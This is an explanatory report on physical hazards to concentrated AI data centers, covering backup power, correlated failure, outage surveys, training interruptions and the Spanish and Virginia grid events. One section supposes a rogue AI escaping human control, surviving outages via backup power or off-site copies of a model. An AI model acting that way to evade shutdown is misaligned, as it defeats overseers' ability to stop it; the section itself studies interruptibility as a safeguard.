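# Physical hazards to concentrated AI computing, and whether its fragility should serve as a check on AI

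## Why one event can stop many AI data centers

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of chips that train AI models and run them for users. Companies have put much of the world's AI computing into a limited number of very large sites, and many of these share a power grid or a region with others. A single solar storm, grid fault, flood, heat wave or war can therefore stop several of them on the same day.

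Engineers usually treat this fragility as a defect and spend money to remove it. There is also a case for keeping it. If a physical event can halt the machines, a rogue AI (an AI system acting outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend) cannot rely on them either. Choosing between these views first requires knowing what the sites depend on and how they fail.

### What a data center needs to run

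A data center normally draws its electricity from the grid. When the voltage sags or the supply fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and electronics, powers the site for some minutes while backup generators start. A load transfer is the switch from the grid to the site's own backup power, and ride-through is staying connected to the grid through a brief disturbance. Every stage can fail, and *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report for the data center research body Uptime Institute, lists UPS units, transfer switches and generators as the parts most often behind major power outages.

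Some of the newest AI sites skip stages of this chain. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company's Fairwater site near Atlanta has no UPS, on-site generators or double power feeds for its GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, because the local grid is reliable enough. Microsoft expects 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of outage a year, for what 99.9 percent would normally cost. That seems sensible in ordinary years, but a single two-day blackout would use up more than fifty years of the outage allowance.

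Other owners build their own power plants. For its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, the company xAI installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers. A plant like this makes a data center less dependent on the grid but dependent on a gas supply. Donnellan and colleagues think it is too early to tell how reliable private plants will be when data center owners run them.

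The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Moving air can cool a rack of conventional servers, which draws 3 to 10 kilowatts according to *State of the Market*, the property firm CBRE's survey of North American data centers. A rack at Fairwater draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as about 90 household space heaters, and needs circulating liquid to cool it. The pumps and chillers also run on electricity, so if backup power reaches the chips but not the cooling, the chips can run only very briefly before they overheat.

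A site also needs fiber links, because even with full power its users cannot reach it without them. It needs workers, though few of them. George Mason University (2026), drawing on figures from Virginia's legislative auditors, reports that about 50 people operate a site that took up to 1,500 to build. A site also needs spare parts, and Donnellan and colleagues describe a global shortage of generators, transformers, switchgear and uninterruptible power supplies, bad enough that some owners buy used equipment or turn to suppliers with no record in the industry. If one event destroyed such equipment at many sites, all their owners would have to wait behind existing orders for replacements.

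### Training and serving

In training, tens of thousands of chips work on one calculation in lockstep. At each step, every chip processes its share of the data, and then the chips exchange the resulting corrections to the model. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so one failed component can idle the entire cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software for AI clusters, estimates that if each network link fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can expect its first failure in less than half an hour.

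Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a failure occurs every 18 minutes at that scale. After each failure, the whole job returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and the restart takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 useful minutes out of 18, or 44 percent. They propose dividing the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, so that when a part breaks, only its replica drops out while the others continue. This raises useful time to 80 percent.

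A cluster of this size does not fit in one building. Meta's spans several buildings, which are close together because even nearby buildings add delay: chips in different buildings take 30 times as long to exchange a message as chips in the same rack. Methods such as the one described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) aim to spread a training run over distant locations. A run occupies the cluster for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to start a run longer than about nine months.

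A blackout erases little progress if such a run saves checkpoints often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends a checkpoint every 5 to 10 minutes, with a second copy in durable storage. If the storage and the chips survive, the run resumes a few minutes behind where it stopped, and the owner also loses the time the site was without power.

Serving users is much easier to spread out. Each request is a small job that any machine with a copy of the model can handle. The handbook treats the machines that generate text as stateless, meaning they store nothing that would be lost in a failure, and a failed machine restarts in under a minute by reloading the model. So a company can serve the same model from many places and route requests around a failed site. CBRE expects demand to shift toward sites of 25 to 75 megawatts for this kind of work.

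Donnellan and colleagues write that serving AI models to users clearly requires high resilience, while the industry still debates how much training needs. Companies built some large training sites quickly, with little protection, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining, although newer sites tend to be sturdier.

One site often does both kinds of work, so its loss also removes serving capacity that other sites must make up. Those sites may have little to spare. CBRE found that only 1.4 percent of leasable capacity was vacant in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, and 0.2 percent in Northern Virginia. Vacancy measures unrented space rather than idle chips, so companies may have more slack than these figures suggest, but a firm that lost a large site could not simply rent another.

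### How concentrated the computing is

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its measure is IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, without cooling. In August 2026 it put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and its current figure is 1,246. For scale, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The five largest sites are these, with computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

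| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Computing (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together the five have about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still listed New Carlisle first, and the group estimates that its figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time. The trend toward larger sites is clearer, since the same ranking projects 2,263 megawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028.

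Four of the five sites in the table lie within the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains. Abilene is on the separate Texas grid. The smallest site is the one whose GPUs have no UPS or backup generators.

AI computing is even more concentrated by country. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has 72 percent of the AI computing delivered since 2022, and China has about 10 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

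Northern Virginia is the best-known cluster. CBRE counts 4,496.5 megawatts of leasable data center capacity there, 41 percent of the total for the main North American markets. That count excludes facilities owned by the big cloud companies. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together hold 17 percent of the worldwide capacity of those facilities, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*. Blackwell (2026), who heads the data center practice at the utility Dominion Energy, reported that the company's data center customers drew 4 gigawatts at the system's 2025 peak. According to the US government's EIA in *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), the whole Dominion zone peaked at 23.9 gigawatts that summer, so data centers made up roughly a sixth of the load.

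These Virginia figures include all data centers, including those that run email and banking. Epoch AI tracks seven large AI sites in Virginia and fifteen in Texas. A disaster in Northern Virginia would probably harm cloud services, and the AI products that run on them, more than it would harm the training of the most advanced models.

### Correlated failure

Concentrated compute is AI computing capacity gathered in a few very large sites, or in many sites that share one grid or region. The second kind is easy to overlook because the capacity is spread across many sites. Whether a company with ten data centers is safer than a company with one depends on the risk of correlated failure, in which several sites fail together from a shared cause.

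Take three sites, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If nothing connects them, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now add a shared cause, such as a collapse of the grid that feeds all three, with a probability of 0.1 percent a year. All three fail if the shared cause strikes, or if it does not and they happen to fail separately:

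0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001.

With the shared cause included, the probability that all the sites fail in the same year is about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of it. Adding sites on the same grid does not help. Ten independent sites would all fail in the same year with a probability of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, but ten sites with the shared cause would still fail together about once in a thousand years. The comparison understates the danger of the shared cause, because independent failures in the same year would seldom overlap, whereas a grid collapse stops every site at once.

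The sites' separate records would not give much warning either. Suppose the shared cause is already included in each site's 1 percent risk. Each site then looks exactly as reliable as before, and the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.1, but the chance of losing all three is still about one in a thousand. A decade of good data on individual sites would most likely include no case of all three failing together.

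The fault tolerance that developers build into training assumes that machines fail independently, so it does not address events that stop many at once. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that finds faulty machines during training by majority vote among machines doing the same work. Wang supports the method with reports from working clusters that failures normally strike single machines independently and that simultaneous failures are extremely rare. That is true of broken chips, but in a blackout there is no healthy majority. Meta's replicas are in neighboring buildings and would all go down if those buildings lost power. Cloud companies try to limit the problem with availability zones, which are groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently of other groups in the same region, but a disaster can cover the whole region.

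A single fault can affect many data centers at once, even if they have different buildings and owners. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) describes how, in July 2024, lightning disturbed the voltage on one 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. About 60 data centers at some 30 substations disconnected, taking 1.5 gigawatts of demand off the grid. Their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) had switched to backup power, as intended. Many also followed a "three-strikes" rule, which kept them on backup after three disturbances within a set time, even though the grid had already cleared the fault. The sites therefore had both the line and similar protective settings in common. Because they had backup power, the event was more of a problem for the grid than for the computing. A site without a UPS would have had far less protection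 from the fault.

### Fragility and interruptibility

People could keep this fragility as a check on AI, or engineer it away for continuity, the ability of computing services to keep running through a hazard. Both options depend on an easily missed distinction between a fragile system, which stops when a hazard strikes, and an interruptible system, which stops when authorized people decide to stop it and lets them choose which computing to stop.

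An accidental outage is a poor safeguard because it is unlikely to happen when it is needed. In the example above, the shared cause has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year. If a rogue AI were dangerous for one month, the chance of the outage falling in that month would be about 1 in 12,000. The outage would be just as likely in a month when the same sites were doing useful work or helping people track down the rogue system. To make the outage happen when needed, someone would have to cause it deliberately. That would itself be a form of interruption, and a crude one, because a regional blackout would also disrupt hospitals.

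A better argument for keeping fragility is that AI systems depend on data centers, which need technicians, fuel and a steady supply of parts. On a Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 percent of them from hardware. An AI system that harmed the people who do the repairs would soon lose its own machines, and a system capable of planning would have a reason to avoid that. This holds only while machines cannot do the repairs themselves, and the dependence does not protect against harms that leave the supply chain intact. The argument also applies more to training models than to serving them, because a rogue copy of a finished model would need only the model file and some working machines, and serving can move away from a disaster more easily than training can.

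A site can in principle be built both to keep running through hazards and to be stopped on purpose. It could have its own turbines and weeks of fuel, along with a switch that lets its operators halt any job. But protection against hazards can remove a means of control that nobody designed as one. A utility can shut down a site without backup power by opening the breaker that feeds it, but a site with UPS and generators will switch to backup power and keep computing. Once an owner adds backup power, the site can be stopped from outside only by a method that works while the generators are running.

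## What data center outage records show

Backup power sometimes fails, and the main public evidence on how often comes from the Uptime Institute. Its 2026 outage analysis, by Donnellan and colleagues, uses two surveys and a log of publicly reported outages. The Global Data Center Survey, which more than 800 operators answered in the second quarter of 2025, covered failures of the data center itself. The Data Center Resiliency Survey, which more than 450 operators answered in February and March 2026, covered any outage of an IT service, including software failures when the building was working. The log lists outages that Uptime found in news reports, social media and company statements, including 122 in 2025.

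Uptime rates the accuracy of its own sources, grading public reports "poor" and surveys "fair/good". It gives its highest grade, "good/very good", to a database of detailed incident reports that its members share under a nondisclosure agreement. Most of those incidents never became outages, and the analysis leaves them out, so outsiders have to rely on the less accurate sources.

The log's poor grade is understandable, because an outage enters it only if journalists or Uptime notice, which favors big consumer services in countries with an open press. Of the log's 2025 outages, 34 percent were serious or severe, compared with 10 percent in the data center survey. Excluding negligible outages, as the log does, would raise the survey's share to only about 16 percent.

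The leading cause of outages also depends on the source. It is power in the data center survey, networking in the resiliency survey (23 percent, versus 21 percent for power), and damaged fiber or cables in the public log. These results are compatible because a cut cable can take a service offline while every server keeps running. The data center survey is the most relevant of the three to physical hazards to computing sites.

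### How often sites fail

In the 2025 survey, 50 percent of 754 respondents said their organization had had an "impactful" outage in the past three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. Most of those who reported an outage said even their worst one was minor, with 39 percent rating it negligible and 34 percent minimal. About one in ten rated it serious or severe, which means it caused at least some financial loss and possibly compliance breaches or a danger to safety. So roughly one in 20 of the operators surveyed had an outage that bad in three years.

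In the newer edition, published in July, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 47 percent of 715 respondents reported an outage, and again one in ten of these outages was serious or severe. The fall since 2020 is much too large to be sampling noise, but some of it comes from larger, newer and better-run data centers making up more of the sample each year. Respondents also answer for their whole organization, so a company with forty sites gives only one answer, as does a company with one site.

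The figures on causes are much less reliable. Power was the primary cause of the most recent impactful outage for 54 percent of respondents in 2024, 45 percent in 2025 and 56 percent in 2026. Only 96 people answered this question in 2025 and 85 in 2026. Even in a random sample of 96, the 45 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 has a margin of about 15 points, so it could easily be chance. Uptime's respondents are also not a random sample, which adds error that can't be calculated.

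In May, Donnellan and colleagues suggested that investment in electrical equipment might partly explain why power's share of impactful data center outages had dropped to 45 percent. By July they were calling that figure unusually low and the new one a possible return to normal. Judging by the numbers, the second reading seems right to me. Pooling the two years gives 50 percent, so power causes about half of these outages, but the surveys cannot show whether that share is rising or falling.

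### How power fails inside a site

The resiliency survey asked 129 respondents who had experienced a significant power outage to name up to three common root causes. UPS failure was the most common answer at 39 percent, followed by transfer switches at 34 percent and generators at 28 percent. When the grid fails, the UPS has to work first, then the generators, then the transfer switch that connects them to the site.

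In a common design, a site's power always flows through the uninterruptible power supply, so an electronic fault there can cut off the servers even while the grid is working. During a grid outage, aging batteries may fail before the generators are ready. A generator may not start for a reason as minor as a flat starter battery. If the transfer switch sticks, the generators run but their power never reaches the servers. If each of these three stages (batteries, generators and transfer switch) works 99 percent of the time, the whole sequence works about 97 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) and fails in roughly 3 out of 100 grid outages.

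Owners reduce this risk with spare equipment. Engineers write N for the equipment a site needs at full load, N+1 for that equipment plus one spare unit, and 2N for two complete sets. In the July survey, 44 percent of respondents said 2N was their most common arrangement for power equipment, and 40 percent said N+1. Spare units provide less protection than a reader might expect from their number, because they often share a maintenance crew, a software version or a room.

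Human error is a common reason that spare systems fail together. In the resiliency survey, 92 percent of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, most commonly because staff didn't follow procedures. In the last quarter of 2025, a procedural error during maintenance stopped the chillers at a CyrusOne data center for 11 hours and disrupted trading on the exchanges run by its customer CME. Equipment shortages also contribute to failures. Donnellan and colleagues report a belief that substitute parts from unproven suppliers contributed to several of them.

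Grid failure is missing from this list because Uptime does not count it as a cause. Uptime reasons that a resilient data center treats its own generators as its primary source of power and the grid as a convenience, so if the servers go down when the grid fails, something on site must have failed too. This rule is sensible for an owner who wants to know what to repair. It is much less useful for judging the danger from grid failures, because the figures don't show how many of the UPS and generator failures began with a grid outage. The rule also makes little sense for GPUs without backup power, like those at Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, which would stop as soon as the grid failed.

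A less reliable grid would also make data centers use their backup systems more often. Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, cites a US Department of Energy warning that grid outages could become 100 times as common by 2030. If the increase were only tenfold, from one outage a year to ten, a site whose backup fails 3 percent of the time would go down about once every 3 years instead of once every 33. Sites can also run low on fuel during long outages. An Airbus data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during the Spanish blackout of 2025.

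### Shared causes and AI sites

None of these surveys records whether other sites failed at the same time. If half of the 754 respondents had outages, the survey would show 50 percent whether those outages happened on scattered days or in a single blackout, so it gives almost no information about correlated failure. Some correlated events may not appear in outage records at all. When about 60 Virginia data centers disconnected from the grid at the same time in July 2024, their backup power worked, so their owners may have had no outage to report.

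Operators pay less attention to shared causes of outages than to their own equipment. Of 310 respondents to the resiliency survey, 80 percent include the site's electrical systems in their risk assessments, but only 39 percent include systemic risk from third parties.

Large AI sites are also mostly absent from outage records. Donnellan and colleagues write that these sites are "not yet a focus" because most opened recently and their designs vary widely. They think these sites may have more outages than ordinary data centers, given the scale and energy use of AI work.

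Some early evidence suggests that AI training strains data centers' own power equipment. Chips work in lockstep during training, so a site's power demand rises and falls sharply. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, interviewed more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said the physical strain was evident. One engineer said a 1-gigawatt site may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Some operators have had to replace the batteries that smooth these swings after only months or even weeks.

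A person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some sites are running closer to 80 percent of the time, which would mean about 73 days offline a year. This is one anonymous estimate about an unknown number of sites, not an industry average. Customers are asking for far more reliability. Microsoft requires 99.999 percent, or about five minutes of outage a year, from a planned campus in West Texas, and the developer has delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028 to allow for the engineering.

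### Interruptions in large training runs

AI developers keep more detailed records of their training runs, but these mostly cover chips and software. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on an older family of models, covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. By the paper's counts, GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419, or 64 percent. (The text gives 58.7 percent, because the percentage for faulty GPUs does not match the count beside it.) Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

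Later runs spent more of their time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run that spent up to 97 percent of its time this way. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, on a run that used several data centers. The companies do not all measure useful time in the same way, so small differences mean little.

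| Training run | Chips | Interruptions | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | one every 3 hours | over 90% |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | one every 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | about two a day | up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | several an hour | 93% |

Salpekar and colleagues describe a later Meta run that had twice as many GPUs as the Llama 3 run but stopped only slightly more often. Per 1,000 servers, interruptions fell from about 3.8 a day to 2.3. Small clusters have the same kinds of problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, and 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times engineers left a server out of a job. A storage bottleneck appeared on about 60 servers but not in tests on two to four, so small tests can miss problems that affect large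 runs.

None of the published breakdowns lists a site-wide power loss as a cause of interruption. The Llama 3 list includes three failed power supplies, all inside individual servers. Salpekar and colleagues attribute two of 678 interruptions to cooling and none to site power. These records are weak evidence that site-wide losses are rare, partly because companies tend to publish the records of runs that succeeded. Also, if a run has no blackout in 54 days, the true rate could still be as high as one every 18 days, at 95 percent confidence.

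Wan and colleagues' recovery plans assume small failures. In their tests on 1,024 machines, the "catastrophic" case was a failed network switch that removed 32 of them. Deliberate stops are also routine. In their records of 778,135 training jobs over three months, engineers stopped and restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, which made up 17 percent of all incidents. The people who run training can therefore already interrupt it, but people outside the company may not be able to.

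Google has trained a model across several data centers, with all the chips in step. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), when a group of chips failed, the run dropped that group and continued at about 97 percent of its speed, losing tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more. Lawrence calls spreading training over several data centers for resilience a "non-starter" with current model designs, because the chips must exchange data with so little delay. Google's run shows that this claim is too strong as a statement about what is technically possible. But it does not show that training can survive the loss of a site, because Google describes recovery from local failures, and dropping a few chips is much easier than dropping an entire data center.

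### How checkpoints limit lost work

Saving a checkpoint, the copy from which a failed run restarts, takes time, but saving too seldom means repeating more work after a failure. If each save pauses training for a time *c*, the saves are a time *T* apart, and failures come on average a time *M* apart, the share of time wasted is roughly

*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure falls on average halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 of progress. The total is smallest when

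*T* = √(2*cM*).

Wan and colleagues found that each save with an older method paused a job on 16,384 GPUs for about 13 seconds. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the best interval between saves would then be about 9 minutes, and the run would waste about 5 percent of its time, not counting restarts. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, the best interval would fall to under 3 minutes and the waste would rise to about 15 percent. Wan and colleagues cut the pause to 0.02 seconds by copying data while training continues. This lets them save at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9 percent.

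These quick backups sit on other machines in the same cluster, so that one local fault will not destroy both copies. A blackout stops all the machines and erases any copy held only in working memory. Meta's newer system also relies on surviving machines. After an ordinary failure, the recovering machines copy the current state from healthy ones, and only a full restart uses remote storage. That storage receives a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a blackout would destroy about 17 minutes of training on average and 33 at most.

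The loss is much greater if the hazard destroys the storage too. In 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data center, and the government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data. A developer can guard against this by keeping a copy of each checkpoint in another region, since even a large checkpoint typically takes up only terabytes. That copy would also survive any blackout meant to stop a rogue AI.

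## Two grid failures: Spain and Portugal in 2025, Northern Virginia in 2026

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all grid power for most of a day, and the large data centers there mostly kept running on generators. On July 22, 2026, the grid in Northern Virginia stayed up, but data centers drawing nearly 4,000 megawatts disconnected from it within about two minutes. The two events are the best evidence so far of how trouble on a shared grid affects computing, and of how computing can affect the grid.

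### The Iberian blackout

This blackout started with too much voltage, whereas most start with too little generation. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that builds up electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and some generators and other equipment can lower it by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage rises too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage.

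According to the expert panel that investigated the collapse for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, power and voltage on the Iberian grid twice swung back and forth between 12:03 and 12:22. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines inside Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Over the next 20 seconds or so, solar and wind plants in several other provinces also disconnected, and the total loss passed 2,000 megawatts.

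Each loss made the next more likely. The transformer at Granada had been carrying reactive power away from the transmission grid, and lines that no longer carried the lost plants' output began producing more reactive power. Many renewable plants in Spain operated at a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, so they did not respond to the rising voltage. Once enough generation was lost, the frequency fell, and automatic schemes cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. This helped the frequency but reduced the load on the lines further. The connections to France opened at about 12:33:21, and by 12:33:24 the Iberian system had collapsed, 27 seconds after the transformer tripped.

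Operators finished restoring the transmission grid shortly after midnight in Portugal and at about 4 a.m. in Spain. The outage therefore lasted up to about 12 hours in Portugal and 15 and a half in Spain, although many customers got power back sooner.

The main commercial data center operators reported that their sites had switched to generators and kept serving customers. They said this while customers were worried, and there is no public site-by-site record to check it against. But a failure at a large site would have been hard to hide from its customers, so their reports are probably broadly right.

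Servers in Madrid could still answer requests from Paris, but most people in Madrid could not reach them because much of what surrounded the data centers had failed. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, recorded an immediate drop of about half in traffic from Portugal compared with a week earlier, and a drop of about 90 percent within five hours. In Spain, traffic fell by about 60 percent at first and 80 percent later. Homes and offices lost power immediately, and the later decline probably came from phones and mobile masts running out of battery.

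### How long the diesel lasts

After the first few minutes, a data center in a blackout depends on its fuel. A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns about 37 percent of that into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour takes about 0.27 liters. A site that draws 100 megawatts (100,000 kilowatts) therefore burns

0.27 × 100,000 × 24 = 648,000 liters a day.

A road tanker carries roughly 30,000 liters, so this site needs about 22 deliveries a day. A site that draws 1 gigawatt needs 216 a day, or about one every seven minutes. That might be possible for a day if the roads are clear and a depot is nearby, but operators could not rely on it for a week.

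A 100-megawatt data center would have burned about 420,000 liters of diesel during the Spanish blackout. The Uptime Institute's design standard sets a minimum of 12 hours of fuel on site, and many owners keep enough for a day or two. A site with only the minimum, running at full load, would have needed a delivery before the grid came back. The fuel would have had to come from depots that need electricity for their pumps, over roads without traffic lights, while hospitals and phone companies were calling the same suppliers. The Airbus data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel even though the outage lasted less than a day.

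An owner can make the fuel last longer by pausing some of the computing. If training uses 80 of the 100 megawatts and the owner pauses it, the generators burn about 130,000 liters a day to supply the remaining 20 megawatts, and the tank lasts five times as long. So in a long blackout, training would probably stop well before the service to users did.

### The Virginia load transfers of July 22, 2026

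PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Dominion Energy owns the power lines in the part that includes Northern Virginia. Their first joint account of the event is *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides with preliminary findings.

At 7:56 a.m. a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose from its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. This caused a short circuit, and breakers at both ends disconnected the line within two or three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds), as Dominion had designed them to. Large grids routinely handle faults of this kind.

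Data centers then began to leave. By Dominion's timeline, 2,970 megawatts went at 7:56:33 and another 1,099 megawatts at 7:57:40. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a loss of 3.8 percent. In Dominion's own zone the load fell from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts, or 22 percent. (The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, PJM's drop is 3,779 and Dominion's is 3,869, which is why most accounts settle on "approximately 3,800".)

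The grid had 3,800 megawatts more generation than load, so its frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to a peak of 60.092, and PJM's exports to its neighbors jumped by about 3,200 megawatts in half a minute. PJM ordered power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that the rules allow. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM had never had a larger load transfer, but according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, it did not significantly harm the grid's reliability.

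### Why the sites left and the voltage rose

A short circuit draws a very large current, and the voltage sags across the surrounding area until the breakers open. PJM and Dominion have not yet published what the data centers' equipment did in 2026. The very similar fault of July 2024 is much better documented, because investigators talked to the data centers' owners afterwards. Their findings are in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory technical standards for the grid.

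In 2024 the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. That is long enough to crash a server, so the UPS takes over. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, and the grid operator sees only a brief dip in demand. A rotary UPS, which uses a spinning flywheel instead of batteries, starts its diesel engine as soon as it takes over, and staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

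A single sag would therefore have kept only part of the load off the grid for long. But many faults are brief, such as when a branch touches a line and falls away, so breakers close again automatically after a fault to test whether the line has recovered. If the fault is permanent, each reclosing causes another sag. In 2024 the breakers at the line's two ends reclosed at staggered times, which produced six sags in 82 seconds.

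Many of the data centers had counters that applied the "three-strikes" rule, typically switching a site to backup power after three sags within a minute. This makes sense for an owner, since a supply that has just failed three times may well fail again. At the third sag, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid together and stayed off for hours.

In 2026, Dominion's breakers reclosed about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, almost the same timing as two years earlier. The first wave of load disconnected soon after the third and fourth sags. The same counters may well have caused this, although PJM has said only that ride-through performance is the likely cause.

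When the load left, the voltage rose, for the same reason as in Spain. A power line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and uses it up in proportion to the square of its current. The net amount is about

*BV*² − 3*I*²*X*,

where *V* is the voltage, *I* the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. If the current halves, the second term falls to a quarter, while the first stays the same or grows. The surplus pushes the voltage up. Utilities also connect banks of capacitors, which produce still more reactive power, to hold the voltage up when demand is heavy. When the demand vanishes, the capacitors are still there.

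A UPS has an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one. According to PJM, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage beyond what more data centers could accept, so they disconnected too, in a second wave. This could have continued, but capacitor banks began to disconnect automatically, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and by 7:59:55 operators had switched in two reactors, which also absorb reactive power.

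The timing and cause of the second wave are less certain than described above. The wave came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reclose the line, so the fifth and sixth sags may have contributed. PJM's chart also shows its total load already down by 3,779 megawatts at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave, so the two records are inconsistent as they stand. Losing load can raise the voltage, and high voltage can cause more load to disconnect, but how much of the 1,099 megawatts was lost this way is still unknown.

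### Earlier transfers in Virginia, Ireland and Texas

Similar events had happened twice before in Northern Virginia, each less than half the size. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the 2024 fault to lightning, while NERC traces it to the failure of a lightning arrestor, a device that protects lines from surges. PJM gives little more than the date and size of the February 2025 event. The Irish figures come from an opinion article by Owens, the founder of an energy data platform, who draws on the Irish grid operators' records.

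| Date | Place | Load that left (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2022 | Ireland | 74 |
| December 13, 2022 | Ireland | 204 |
| July 10, 2024 | Northern Virginia | about 1,500 |
| January 26, 2025 | Ireland | 321 |
| February 17, 2025 | Dominion zone | about 1,500 |
| May 8, 2025 | Ireland | 387 |
| July 22, 2026 | Northern Virginia | about 3,800 |

Demand on the whole island of Ireland averages only about 5,000 megawatts, so a loss of 387 megawatts is nearly 8 percent of the total, twice the share that PJM lost in 2026. PJM also belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which spreads a disturbance across many generators, while Ireland has only limited links to its neighbors.

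Both series grow over time, but seven events are too few to fit a trend, and the size of each depends on where the fault occurred. A fault in a given place will move more load if more data centers surround it, and Dominion's data centers have grown quickly. Its slides list maximum loads of 4,248 megawatts for the Loudoun County cluster and 2,186 megawatts for the Prince William County cluster. The July transfer equaled about 60 percent of the two combined. The clusters do not peak at the same time, so the transfer was probably a higher share of the load running that morning.

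Other electronic loads behave similarly. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports that grid operators recorded 25 losses of 100 to 400 megawatts at cryptocurrency mines in Texas and the Eastern Interconnection between late 2023 and early 2025. Owens also describes a large industrial plant on the Texas coast that dropped 400 to 700 megawatts on eight occasions from 2020 to 2023. Changes to the settings of its motor drives and controls then improved its behavior, which suggests that data centers may be able to fix much of the problem by changing settings rather than hardware.

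### Ride-through rules

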